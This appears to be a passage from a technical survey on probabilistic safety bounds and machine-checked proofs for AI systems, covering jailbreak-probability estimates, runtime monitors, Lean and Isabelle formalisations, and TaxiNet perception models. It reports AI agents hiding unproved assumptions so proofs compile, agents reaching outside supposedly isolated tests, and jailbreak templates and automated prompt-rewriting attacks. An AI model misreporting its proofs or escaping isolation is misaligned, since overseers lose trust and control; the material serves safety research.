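The result is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a text that the judge would classify as harmful. Adding the unknown share gives an upper bound, which could be far higher. If two tokens covered 99% of the probability at every step, at least 92% would remain after eight steps. If they covered 80%, only 17% would remain, and with a computed harmful probability of 0.004, the true value could be anywhere from 0.004 to about 0.84. The published tables list the harmful share but not the unknown share.

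Kapoor and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely token. The next table compares these results with the calculated probability of a harmful answer, first for the original requests and then for the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, which reword a request to get around a refusal. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one template produced a harmful answer in repeated sampling.

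| Model | Original request | Best of 18 templates | Requests answered under some template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

To check the calculation, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 request-template combinations and had a separate classifier judge them. Combinations with a higher calculated probability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. The calculation is therefore a good guide to where testers should look, but its measure of harm depends on the judge. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the numbers may change if a provider updates the judging model.

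### Is the abstract process a Markov chain?

A language model with fixed weights and settings calculates the next token's probabilities from the text so far, so Kapoor and colleagues' chain is Markov by construction. This does not hold for an agent that also reads web pages or changes files, unless the state includes everything outside the text that can affect what happens next.

ProbGuard's abstract states leave out most of the agent's history. Suppose the household agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on, half the time for a short errand and half the time for a long one. Short errands never lead to a violation, and long ones do with probability 0.2. If the abstract state doesn't include the length of the errand, the learned chain gives a risk of 0.1 for both. A monitor that intervenes when the estimated risk is above 0.15 would never intervene, even though the true risk of a long errand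 exceeds that threshold. More data would make the 0.1 estimate more precise but would not distinguish long errands from short ones.

The average failure probability over all runs is still correct in this example. The learned chain's failure probability equals the share of failed runs because of the counts alone, so this holds even if the process isn't Markov. Predictions from the middle of a run can be wrong if the process isn't Markov.

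Timing causes similar errors. If a traffic light stays red for exactly 30 seconds and the model takes ten steps per second, the learned chain gives the light a 1/300 chance of changing at each step. It therefore predicts that about 14% of red lights last more than a minute. For traffic laws that require the car to respond within a deadline, ProbGuard partly addresses this by adding a countdown to the state.

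An analyst can look for such errors by checking whether the next transition depends on how the run reached its current state. If it does, the state definition must include more information, but each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of states and leaves less data for each. The check can also miss weak or rare dependence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

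### After an update or under attack

Data from one version of a model don't automatically apply to the next. In the retry loop, an update that raises the failure probability per step from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ almost doubles the overall failure probability, to 0.0196. Even a developer who knew the old probability exactly would need about two million steps to detect the change reliably. If every release has to meet a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, the rule of three requires about 30,000 runs without a failure per release, unless someone can prove a limit on how much the update changed the model. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards.

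An attacker can invalidate a bound without changing the model. Suppose an agent fails on one request in 10,000 and always fails on that one. A test of 300 random requests has a 97% chance of finding no failures, which would support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. This bound holds for users whose requests resemble the test, but an attacker who finds the bad request can make the agent fail every time.

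A certified bound against attackers would cover every prompt, with the choice of prompt modelled as an action in an MDP. The 18 templates show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the figures in the table. Kapoor and colleagues also ran an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided by a judge's ratings or by the probability they calculated. On Llama-3.1-8B, each version succeeded in a little under 60% of runs, but in 78.4% of runs at least one of the two succeeded. Each search missed attacks that the other found, so a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

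### What a proof assistant could check

The step from data to bound is ordinary mathematics, so a proof assistant could check all of it. Some projects have already done this for bounds on the errors of learning algorithms. The theorem would state that, for every Markov chain with the given states and possible transitions, the calculated bound is at least the true failure probability with probability 95% over the random data. Its proof would combine the validity of each interval, the division of the 5% chance of error among the intervals, and the worst-case model check. The certificates for finite MDPs would cover the model check, because an adversary that picks values within the intervals is like one that picks actions.

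Such proofs would be valuable because people often make mistakes in this step. Kueffner and colleagues describe flawed proofs, and Budde and colleagues had to correct two reversed inequalities in their own published paper. A kernel would not accept a proof that uses the same confidence again at every check.

The theorem would assume that the samples are independent and come from the same chain that later runs will follow. A proof assistant can ensure that the theorem states this assumption, but it can't test whether the data satisfy it. If someone deletes the failed runs from the log, the theorem is still true, but the bound it gives is too low.

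## What have proof assistants established about learning algorithms, and what does the work cost?

Textbooks contain many theorems about learning algorithms, for example about how fast an algorithm finds a good policy or how much data it needs. People have checked some of these theorems with proof assistants, and AI systems now write many of the proofs. Few of the theorems bound a probability of failure, but a proof that a trained system is safe could use several of them.

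### Planning with known probabilities

Planning algorithms compute a policy for an MDP whose probabilities are known. They usually maximise the total reward, discounted at each step by a factor γ below 1. Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, proved that every finite MDP with discounted rewards has a policy that is optimal from every state. They also proved that policy iteration finds such a policy in finite time, and that value iteration finds a policy whose value is within any chosen distance ε of the best. In the same year, Vajjha and colleagues proved similar results in Rocq.

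These theorems guarantee a result after finitely many rounds. Each round of discounted value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the last round changed no value by more than d, the remaining error is at most dγ/(1 − γ), which is 9d for γ = 0.9. Stopping when the values change little is safe here if the threshold allows for this factor, although the same rule can fail badly for reachability probabilities.

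Schäffeler used the same property to speed up verified code. A fast floating-point program runs every round except the last, which the verified program runs. As with a certificate, it doesn't matter how the earlier values were found.

Both Isabelle projects exposed problems in the proofs they followed. Chevallier and Fleuriot had to repair weaknesses in a pen-and-paper proof that an optimal policy exists. Schäffeler fixed a mistake in a textbook proof about Gauss–Seidel value iteration, which uses each new value as soon as it is available.

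However, the policy with the best discounted total can have a higher probability of failure. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1 and γ is 0.9. A certain crash in 30 steps then has an expected discounted penalty of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, while a 10% risk of crashing immediately has one of 0.1. A planner choosing between them picks the certain crash, and the theorem that its policy is optimal still holds.

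### Learning from samples

A learning algorithm has to work from experience because it doesn't know the probabilities. Many such algorithms keep an estimate x and move it part of the way towards each new observation y:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ(yₙ − xₙ).

With αₙ = 1/(n + 1), the estimate is the running average of the observations. The steps have to shrink so that the noise averages out, but if they shrink too fast, the estimate can stop short of its target. The usual Robbins–Monro conditions require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum.

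Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, used Rocq to prove a general result of this kind, which Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. Each new value is a rule T applied to all the earlier values, plus noise. The noise must have average zero given the past, and its variances must have a finite sum. The rule must also bring the latest value x closer to a target x*, in the sense that

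|T − x*| ≤ max(aₙ, (1 + bₙ)|x − x*| − cₙ).

Here aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are non-negative, aₙ tends to zero, the sum of the bₙ is finite and the sum of the cₙ is infinite. The values then converge to x* with probability 1. The theorem covers a single number, not a table of them, and gives no rate of convergence.

Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps a table. Each entry q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for that state and action towards the reward plus the discount factor γ times the largest entry for the next state.

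Zhang (*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, 2025) proved in Lean that this table converges to the true values with probability 1. The proof assumes that the MDP is finite and that a fixed policy chooses the actions during training. Under that policy, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and visits must not follow a fixed cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features.

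The proof resembles a supermartingale certificate. It uses a non-negative measure z of the table's distance from the true values, and shows that after a step of size T the average of z is at most

(1 − T)z + CT²,

for some constant C. Unlike a certificate, z can rise on average. But the added terms have a finite sum, while the step sizes have an infinite one, and together these force z to zero.

Machine-checking is valuable in this field because published convergence proofs have contained serious errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum suggests that one of its major results was entirely wrong.

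### Why convergence doesn't bound today's failures

Suppose the delivery robot learns on a test track, where someone puts it back on the road after every crash or docking. At each step it chooses between fast and slow by coin toss. A crash carries a penalty of 1, and every entry in the table starts at 0. With suitable step sizes, this setup meets the assumptions of the Q-learning theorem. The table therefore converges to the true values, according to which driving slowly is better.

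The robot has a 58% chance of completing its first 100 steps on the road without a crash. If it does, every entry is still 0, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list may choose to drive fast. That policy crashes with probability 0.1 on a real outing, twice the probability under the optimal policy.

The theorem can't rule this out, because what happens in any finite number of steps doesn't affect a limit. A learner that drove fast for its first billion steps before it began to learn would also converge.

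A finite-sample theorem would have to bound the error in the table after a given number of steps, with a stated confidence. If every entry is within ε of its true value, the policy that picks the best entry in each state loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of discounted reward, or 20ε for γ = 0.9. Zhang expects the same framework to give rates of convergence, but had not formalised them. Even those rates would concern reward rather than the probability of failure. A more direct way to bound the failure probability of the policy in use today is to fix that policy and analyse the resulting Markov chain, however the policy was trained.

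### Bounds for a finite sample

Generalisation bounds do give numbers for a finite sample. They limit how much worse a classifier can do on new inputs than on the examples used to train it. Suppose training picks one of N possible classifiers using n independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate of every one of them is at most its observed error rate plus

√(ln(N/δ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039 for a single classifier chosen in advance and 0.092 for one chosen from a million. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000 possible settings, which gives a margin of about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound holds but is uninformative. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

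More advanced theorems replace the count N with a measure of how flexible the classifiers are, such as Rademacher complexity, which measures how well they can fit random labels. Sonoda and colleagues formalised bounds of this type in Lean in 2025. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) goes further by considering only the candidates close to the best one, which can give much tighter bounds, and applies these results to least-squares regression.

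Their library also includes a concentration theorem for functions of independent standard normal variables. In the standard form of the theorem, if moving the inputs by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most 1, then the output is more than 4 away from its average with probability at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. This bound holds for any number of variables, so a proof about systems of every size could use it.

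For a classifier that has already been trained, fresh test data often give a better bound, because the interval calculations in the previous section don't depend on how many classifiers were possible. Both approaches bound the average error rate over inputs like those in the sample. To get from that error rate to a failure probability for a whole system, one also needs a model of what the system does after an error.

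### Assuming the hard part

Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and warns about the gap. Authors therefore often report that their work contains no "sorry". But the proof of a difficult result can still be missing, because an author can state the result as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports Lean proofs of all five of its theoretical results with no "sorry", but takes several standard theorems as axioms because Lean's library lacked them in a convenient form. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports 57 theorems with no "sorry" and 12 axioms about matrices. Both papers disclose their axioms, which are well-known results. The main danger is probably that one of them is misstated, since a false axiom can make any statement provable.

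A hypothesis is harder to notice than an axiom because it appears in the theorem's statement, after the word "if", and not in Lean's list of axioms. For example, the kernel will accept a proof that every robot with a crash probability of at most 0.1 has a crash probability of at most 0.2. The theorem is correct, but before applying it to a particular robot, someone still has to show that the robot's crash probability is at most 0.1.

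In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask when an AI coding agent that keeps revising its own work will stop improving. One theorem assumes that each round raises the average of a quality score that can't exceed 1. If the average starts at 0.4, it can rise by at most 0.6, so at most 60 rounds can each add 0.01. The theorem's Lean proof takes two basic properties of averages as hypotheses, although Lean's library already includes such properties.

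Another theorem bounds the error of a combined predictor on new tasks. Its proof assumes the bound that Schapire and colleagues published in 1998, which contains nearly all of the statistical argument. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their repository contains no axioms of its own and no "sorry", so Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from the 1998 bound, but not the bound itself.

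The work was still useful to them because trying to prove a conjecture in Lean turned up a counterexample. They had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent, but two agents that reach different answers of equal quality do no better together than either does alone.

An AI agent that can't prove a step can also add that step to the main theorem as an assumption without telling anyone, and the result still compiles. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. In "definition drift", the agent hides the assumption inside a definition. For example, it could define a "delivery robot" as a three-state Markov chain with a crash probability of at most 0.1, and then easily prove that every delivery robot meets the limit.

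Wei and colleagues assign a separate AI agent to check every hypothesis and every part of a definition. For each one, the agent must find a supporting passage in the source textbook or explain why Lean needs it. Assumptions that fail this test go back for a new proof, or the agent reports them. People also audited the proofs of the main theorems.

### Theorems that apply to nothing

A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose a theorem assumes that a finite chain can reach a crash from every state and also has a positive chance of never crashing. As shown earlier, no finite chain satisfies both assumptions. A proof assistant will therefore accept a proof of any conclusion from them, including a crash probability of 0.

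Authors can guard against this by proving that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues include such examples, which they call non-vacuity witnesses, for some of their theorems. Isabelle's locales, which group assumptions under a name, offer a similar test, because the user must prove that a particular MDP satisfies every assumption before applying the locale's theorems to it. Chevallier and Fleuriot note that contradictory assumptions inside a locale can't spread to the rest of Isabelle.

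Applying a theorem to the system it was written for is a better test of its usefulness than finding one example that satisfies its assumptions. If the only example is a robot with a single state, the theorem isn't vacuous, but its assumptions may still exclude every robot that anyone would build.

### What the proofs cost

Hölzl and Nipkow's proofs about ZeroConf and Crowds give an idea of the cost before AI systems could help. The next table compares them with recent work in Lean:

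| Subject | Approximate lines | Reported effort | Who wrote the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroConf | 260 | A couple of days | People |
| Crowds | 1,060 | A couple of weeks | People |
| Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning | 10,000 | Three months, part-time | One person, with help from AI |
| Statistical learning theory | 30,000 | 500 supervised hours | An AI agent, following human plans |

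Assuming eight-hour days, the two older proofs were written at about 15 lines an hour and the learning-theory project at 60. The real difference could be larger or smaller, since the subjects and proof languages differ and AI-written proofs may be longer than necessary. Hölzl and Nipkow could also use an existing theory of Markov chains, while Zhang and colleagues had to build much of the theory they needed.

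The length of a formal proof often has little to do with how difficult the mathematics seems. The Q-learning proof needed about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, to show that the average outcome given the past is the sum of the possible outcomes weighted by the chain's transition probabilities. Most readers would accept this without comment. The proof was long because Lean defines such averages very abstractly and its construction of infinite runs covers processes much more general than Markov chains.

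Zhang was new to Lean and used language models to learn it, search the library and prove small lemmas. In November 2025, he judged that the models could not have completed the project with little or no human help. They were good at proving statements that were already formalised, but not at writing precise statements or designing a framework.

By mid-2026, AI systems could write whole proofs in some projects. Pfaffelhuber (2026), in *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game*, had versions of Claude write the complete Lean formalisation of a paper about an MDP. In the game, a player flips n coins and loses if none shows heads. Otherwise the player sets aside at least one head and flips the remaining coins again. The player wins once no coins are left. If heads is more likely than tails, the best strategy is to set aside a single head each time, unless every coin shows heads. The proof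 covers every n, so it determines the best winning probability for an infinite family of MDPs. Pfaffelhuber supplied the mathematical ideas, chose what to prove and reviewed every edit.

*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports that an AI system wrote 7,384 lines of Lean about the convergence of an optimisation method, and that Lean's kernel accepted them in 155 seconds. Lean's comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement, then confirmed the ten main theorems.

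Success rates are also high for small programs. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave language models 423 formal specifications and asked for programs with Lean proofs of correctness. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% with up to 50 calls per specification. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the result doesn't measure how well a model can write them. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks.

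AI systems have made similar progress in protocol verification. In *The End of Consensus Research?* by Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), an AI agent designed, programmed, tested and verified a protocol that keeps copies of a database in agreement. This took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $199. Lean checked a proof that the modelled protocol is safe, meaning that clients never see inconsistent results in any execution. Attempts to verify existing protocols in the same way revealed four previously unreported safety flaws.

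The $199 doesn't include the time people spent building the agent's knowledge base, program skeleton and library of definitions and proofs. The safety theorem involves no probabilities and doesn't guarantee that a client ever gets an answer, so a protocol that never replies would satisfy it. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that human experts are still essential before, during and after the search.

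### What people still have to check

The reader of a machine-checked proof doesn't have to follow the proof, but must read the theorem and the definitions it uses. Pfaffelhuber collected the main theorems and seven shared definitions in two files, so a referee knows what to read.

Those definitions include a recursive equation for the winning probability. With two coins and a 60% chance of heads, it gives 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648. If someone mistakenly let the player flip again after two tails, the answer would be 0.648/0.84, or about 0.77. Lean would accept correct proofs about either game, so a person has to compare the equation with the rules.

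Names can also be misleading. As Zhang points out, the condition IsMarkovKernel in Lean's library means only that the probabilities from each state add up to 1, not that the next state depends only on the current one.

Even an established definition can be wrong. Burgelin and colleagues used Sela and colleagues' corrected definition of linearizability, which requires the responses that clients see to match some single order of their commands.

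The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the paper. An appendix to *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) lists where its Lean statements depart from the text, and notes that one extension was added too late for the Lean work to cover it. Without such a list, a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked everything in the paper.

When proofs take little work to produce, people can use them to test their definitions. Schäffeler defined the value of a policy from the probabilities of infinite runs, as the textbook does, and then proved that it equals a simpler sum used in earlier formalisations. A mistake in only one of the two definitions would probably have made that proof fail. An AI system could produce many such checks, including proofs that a definition gives the right answer in simple cases. These checks wouldn't catch a mistake that both definitions share,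 such as using a discounted cost when the user wanted the probability of a crash.

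## Where does a hand-built model limit what a proof or a model check shows?

A theorem such as the one about ZeroConf holds for all values of its parameters. To get a number for a real network, someone has to fill in those values, and even experts can get them wrong.

### Two values in the wrong order

In *Interactive verification of Markov chains*, Hölzl and Nipkow apply their theorem to a network with sixteen hosts, three probes and a 1% chance that an exchange of probe and reply fails. In their notation, q = 16/65024, N = 2 and p = 0.01. They state that the probability of an address collision is at most 10⁻¹³, and their slides repeat this bound. But their own formula gives

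q·p³ / (1 − q(1 − p³)) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is about 2,500 times higher.

The Isabelle file in the Archive of Formal Proofs contains a likely cause. Hölzl declares the parameters in the order N, p, q but supplies the values 2, 16/65024 and 0.01, so Isabelle uses 16/65024 as the chance that an exchange fails and 0.01 as the chance of picking a used address. The file proves a bound of 10⁻¹², which holds for the network these values describe. That network has about 650 hosts, loses one exchange in 4,064, and has a collision probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

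This explanation comes from reading the file and redoing the arithmetic, not from a published correction. It may be incomplete, because 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ is still above the paper's bound of 10⁻¹³.

The general theorem is correct, so the mistake affects only the example. Isabelle accepts the exchanged values because the theorem requires only that p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. The file also proves that the average cost is at most 7 milliseconds, but this doesn't reveal the mistake, since the average is about 6.0 milliseconds with the values in either order.

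An engineer who relied on the published bound might choose three probes to meet a target of 10⁻¹², although the formula requires five. Isabelle allows values to be supplied by name instead of by position, which would make exchanging them by mistake much less likely. Proving a lower bound as well would have exposed the error, because nobody could have proved that the collision probability is at least 10⁻¹⁰ with the values exchanged. An upper bound alone doesn't expose it, because the bound still holds when the calculated probability is far too low.

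A model's documentation can also disagree with its code. In one passage, PRISM's web page on ZeroConf gives the probability that a new host picks a free address as (8128 − N)/8128, where N is the number of other hosts. The page's introduction, a later passage and the code all use 65,024 addresses, exactly eight times as many. With 1,000 hosts, the smaller number would make a collision about nine times as likely.

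The published results match the Isabelle formula only for 65,024 addresses, so the analysis probably used the right number. The error in the description would still matter to someone who rebuilt the model from it. Neither a model checker nor a proof assistant checks the description against the code, although the description is what most people read.

### Failures with a shared cause

A model's structure can also be wrong even if its numbers are right. The ZeroConf chain assumes that exchanges fail independently, so three exchanges all fail with probability p³ = 10⁻⁶. Suppose the laptop's link is also down for all three probes with probability 10⁻⁴. The three exchanges then all fail with probability about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and the collision probability rises from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem is still true of the chain, but the chain doesn't include these outages.

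Sending more probes hardly helps if the outage lasts for the whole attempt. If d is the probability of an outage, the collision probability becomes

q·x / (1 − q(1 − x)), where x = d + (1 − d)pᴺ⁺¹.

Since x is never below d, the collision probability stays above 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ for any number of probes. The original formula gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for five probes, which is a million times too low.

The outages raise p, the failure rate of a single exchange, only from 1% to about 1.01%, and detecting the difference would take millions of exchanges. An engineer who recorded exchanges in groups of three would find the problem sooner, because 100,000 groups would be expected to include about ten triple failures with the outages and probably none without them. It is therefore worth measuring the joint event directly, as well as the single failure rate from which the proof calculates it.

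Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily fix this. In PRISM's much larger ZeroConf model, each message still has a fixed probability of being lost, whatever happened to the previous one.

### Replacing a camera with a table

A neural network's errors are especially likely to share a cause, such as glare in several photographs in a row. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a photograph of the taxiway to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

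A model checker can't explore every possible photograph, so they replaced the camera and the network with tables of error rates. They divided the aeroplane's position into five zones, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it reported each zone and heading. The table for headings is:

| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
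|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, the network reported the right heading for 70% of the images and the right zone for 62%.

At each step, the model draws a reading at random from the row for the aeroplane's true state. The controller uses this reading to choose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight, and the aeroplane moves accordingly. The system fails if the aeroplane gets more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the model depends on the number of zones and headings, not on the size of the network. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate a failure probability over 30 steps.

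A short case can be worked out by hand from the published tables and controller. Suppose the aeroplane starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns it right at the first step with probability 26.6%, mostly because the network misclassifies a straight heading as left. In the model, a second right turn then has probability 3.7% and takes the aeroplane past the 35-degree limit. The probability of exceeding the limit within two steps is about 1%. Over unlimited time, failure is certain because the chain is finite and can always reach failure.

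The team also tested a guard, a set of rules that detect patterns of network activity associated with large errors. If a photograph fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images pass, and the network is more accurate on these. With the tables for these images, the chance of turning too far within two steps falls to about 0.4%.

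### What the table leaves out

The model draws each reading independently, so an error at one step doesn't make the same error more likely at the next. Suppose instead that the light is bad on 10.7% of occasions and doesn't change between the two steps. In bad light, the network reports every heading as left. In good light, it never reports a right heading as left, and its other error rates leave the overall table unchanged.

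The chance of turning too far within two steps is now about 3.1%, because bad light causes both of the necessary mistakes. It makes the controller turn the aeroplane right, and then makes the network misclassify the new heading. Of the aeroplanes that turn right at the first step, 34% are in bad light, so the error rate for right headings is much higher among them than in the original set of images.

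Dependence can also make the system safer. If the network never reports straight as left under the conditions that make it report right as left, the probability can be as low as 0.05%. The same table is therefore compatible with results that differ by a factor of more than 60.

The model treats the guard's repeated attempts as independent, as the ZeroConf model does with repeated probes. Each new photograph fails the check with probability 17.9%, so three in a row fail with probability 0.6% and five in a row with probability 0.02%. But a photograph taken a moment later probably has the same glare as the first. If glare lasts long enough to spoil every attempt on 1% of occasions, the system aborts at least 1% of the time, however many attempts the designer allows. The very small probability of aborting that Păsăreanu and colleagues report therefore depends on the attempts being independent.

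They state that the distribution of images must stay fixed and that their test images must be independent samples from it. They also treat errors in position and heading as independent of each other, and note that a joint table would be more precise. The same images could supply that table. But single photographs don't show dependence over time, so measuring it requires sequences recorded while the aeroplane moves.

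Confidence intervals for the error rates cover only the error from having a limited number of images, so they don't solve this problem. The intervals in this study also leave out transitions that never appeared in the data. One of these is reporting a left heading as right, which can make an aeroplane already heading left turn further left.

Another remedy is to include the lighting in the model's state, with a separate table for each condition. In the example above, this gives the correct 3.1%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the analysis of TaxiNet into scenarios. Someone still has to know which conditions matter and have enough images for each.

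### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a world model that describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the model. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also allow more behaviour than can really occur, as a precaution.

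Under the proposal, how much detail a model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system, so nobody has to write down a model of the whole world, which would be impossible. For example, the delivery robot's bound holds for every policy, and therefore for any neural network, but only if the model correctly lists everything the robot can do.

Such a list can be hard to get right even for software. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from tests that were meant to be isolated, so developers have to check any assumption that a test is isolated.

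Building world models is still the main obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but says that such models "remain challenging to construct". It also lists two approaches that don't need a single model to cover as much of the world. One turns part of what a learned system knows into formally verified code, and the other builds systems from smaller verified components.

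In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about explicit models. They consider systems such as self-driving cars and household robots, which must work in many different places and around people. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment, and dangerous situations are so rare that most data contain little information about them. A simple model will therefore probably miss some of these situations. A model loose enough to include them all may treat so many safe situations as dangerous that its bound is useless.

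TaxiNet illustrates both problems. If the model allows the network to report anything, the worst-case probability that the aeroplane turns too far within two steps is 1, which is a valid but useless bound. Using the table of error rates instead gives 1%, but this isn't a valid bound if the errors depend on each other.

He and colleagues propose to use formal verification only for the situations it can handle, and to estimate the remaining risk by sampling from a simulator. They prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold if the sum of four quantities is below it:

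- the failure rate in the simulated samples
- the error from having a limited number of samples
- the effect of differences between the simulated and the real AI system
- the effect of differences between the simulated and the real environment

A simulator is more practical than a hand-built model in one respect, because it can learn complicated patterns from data without anyone writing out the transition probabilities. But a simulator is also a model, and it can leave out events that happen in reality. One threshold for aircraft is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. If some event occurs once in a million flight hours and always causes a crash, but the simulator never produces it, the simulator misses 10⁻⁶ failures per flight hour from that event alone. That error is a thousand times the threshold, and running the simulator for longer can't reduce it.

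Real tests would avoid this gap, but by the rule of three, they would need three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 340,000 years. He and colleagues acknowledge that the last two quantities are hard to calculate. They also say that without a general framework for doing so, nobody can be sure the sampling approach will be reliable in practice.

This criticism is strongest for robots in homes and on public roads, where nobody has a model that is both complete and precise enough to be useful. It is weaker for a system whose designers can restrict what it does, because the model then has less to cover. The critics' alternative still depends on how well a model matches the world.

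### Contracts for the part nobody can model

An assume–guarantee contract removes the need to model the camera and the network in detail. One proof shows that the rest of the system is safe if the network's readings meet a stated condition, and separate evidence has to show that they meet it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts of this kind, which limit a vision system's errors tightly enough to verify the whole system.

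Under the contract for headings, TaxiNet's controller never turns the aeroplane further in the same direction, provided the network always reports the heading correctly after the aeroplane has turned left or right. This holds whatever the network reports about position, and whatever it reports while the aeroplane heads straight. The proof needs no error rates or assumption of independence. But when the aeroplane is heading right, the network reports this correctly only 51.6% of the time, so it doesn't meet the contract's condition.

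The next table compares the assumptions for an aeroplane that starts on the centre line and heads straight:

| Assumption about the network's readings | Chance of turning too far within two steps |
|---|---|
| They can be anything | 1 in the worst case |
| Errors have the measured rates and are independent over time | 1.0% |
| Errors have the measured rates and share a cause | 3.1% in the example with bad light |
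| Errors have the measured rates and tend to exclude each other | 0.05% in the second example |
| The heading is always correct after a turn | 0 |

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also applies assume–guarantee reasoning to TaxiNet. It models the controller and the aircraft, and assumes the worst case for the network instead of using its error rates. Developers can use the resulting conditions as a precise training goal, even if the current network doesn't meet them.

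Similar contracts are possible for software built around a language model. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) uses Lean to check structured calculations on a model's output and lists every unproved assumption by name. One assumption is that another model correctly judges whether a source supports a claim. Koomullil does not claim to prove that an answer is correct about the world.

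In one of Koomullil's experiments, an agent worked with files in a controlled environment, and Lean checked conditions on each action before the agent carried it out. The checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions the experiment introduced, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The remaining third got through because the conditions didn't cover them, not because a proof was wrong. The test was small and reported in a company preprint, but it gives an idea of how much a specification can miss.

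### Checking a model in a new place

A vision system may make more errors in a new environment. To account for this, Peper and colleagues first use runs from the original environment to build an interval MDP with a range for each error rate. A model checker then computes the worst-case probability of failure, β. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates all lie within the ranges. They conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

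Suppose the model allows an error rate between 10% and 14%, and the network makes 130 errors on 1,000 images from a new airport. If all error rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is in that range is about 81%. With 160 errors, it is about 3%. The bound β is the same in both cases, but the second result gives almost no reason to believe that the bound applies to the new airport.

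Peper and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that follows waypoints and on a car that has to gather speed to climb a hill. In the second case, a neural network estimates the car's position from images, but the controller receives the car's true velocity. They report that the method reliably distinguished the original environment from changed ones.

Ranges also protect against some dependence. The worst case can use a different error rate at every step, so the bound is valid if the true rate, given whatever has happened before, stays within the range. But in the bad-light example, the rate of reporting right as left is 100% in bad light and 0% in good light. A range that covers both would have to run from 0% to 100%, which is as uninformative as allowing any reading.

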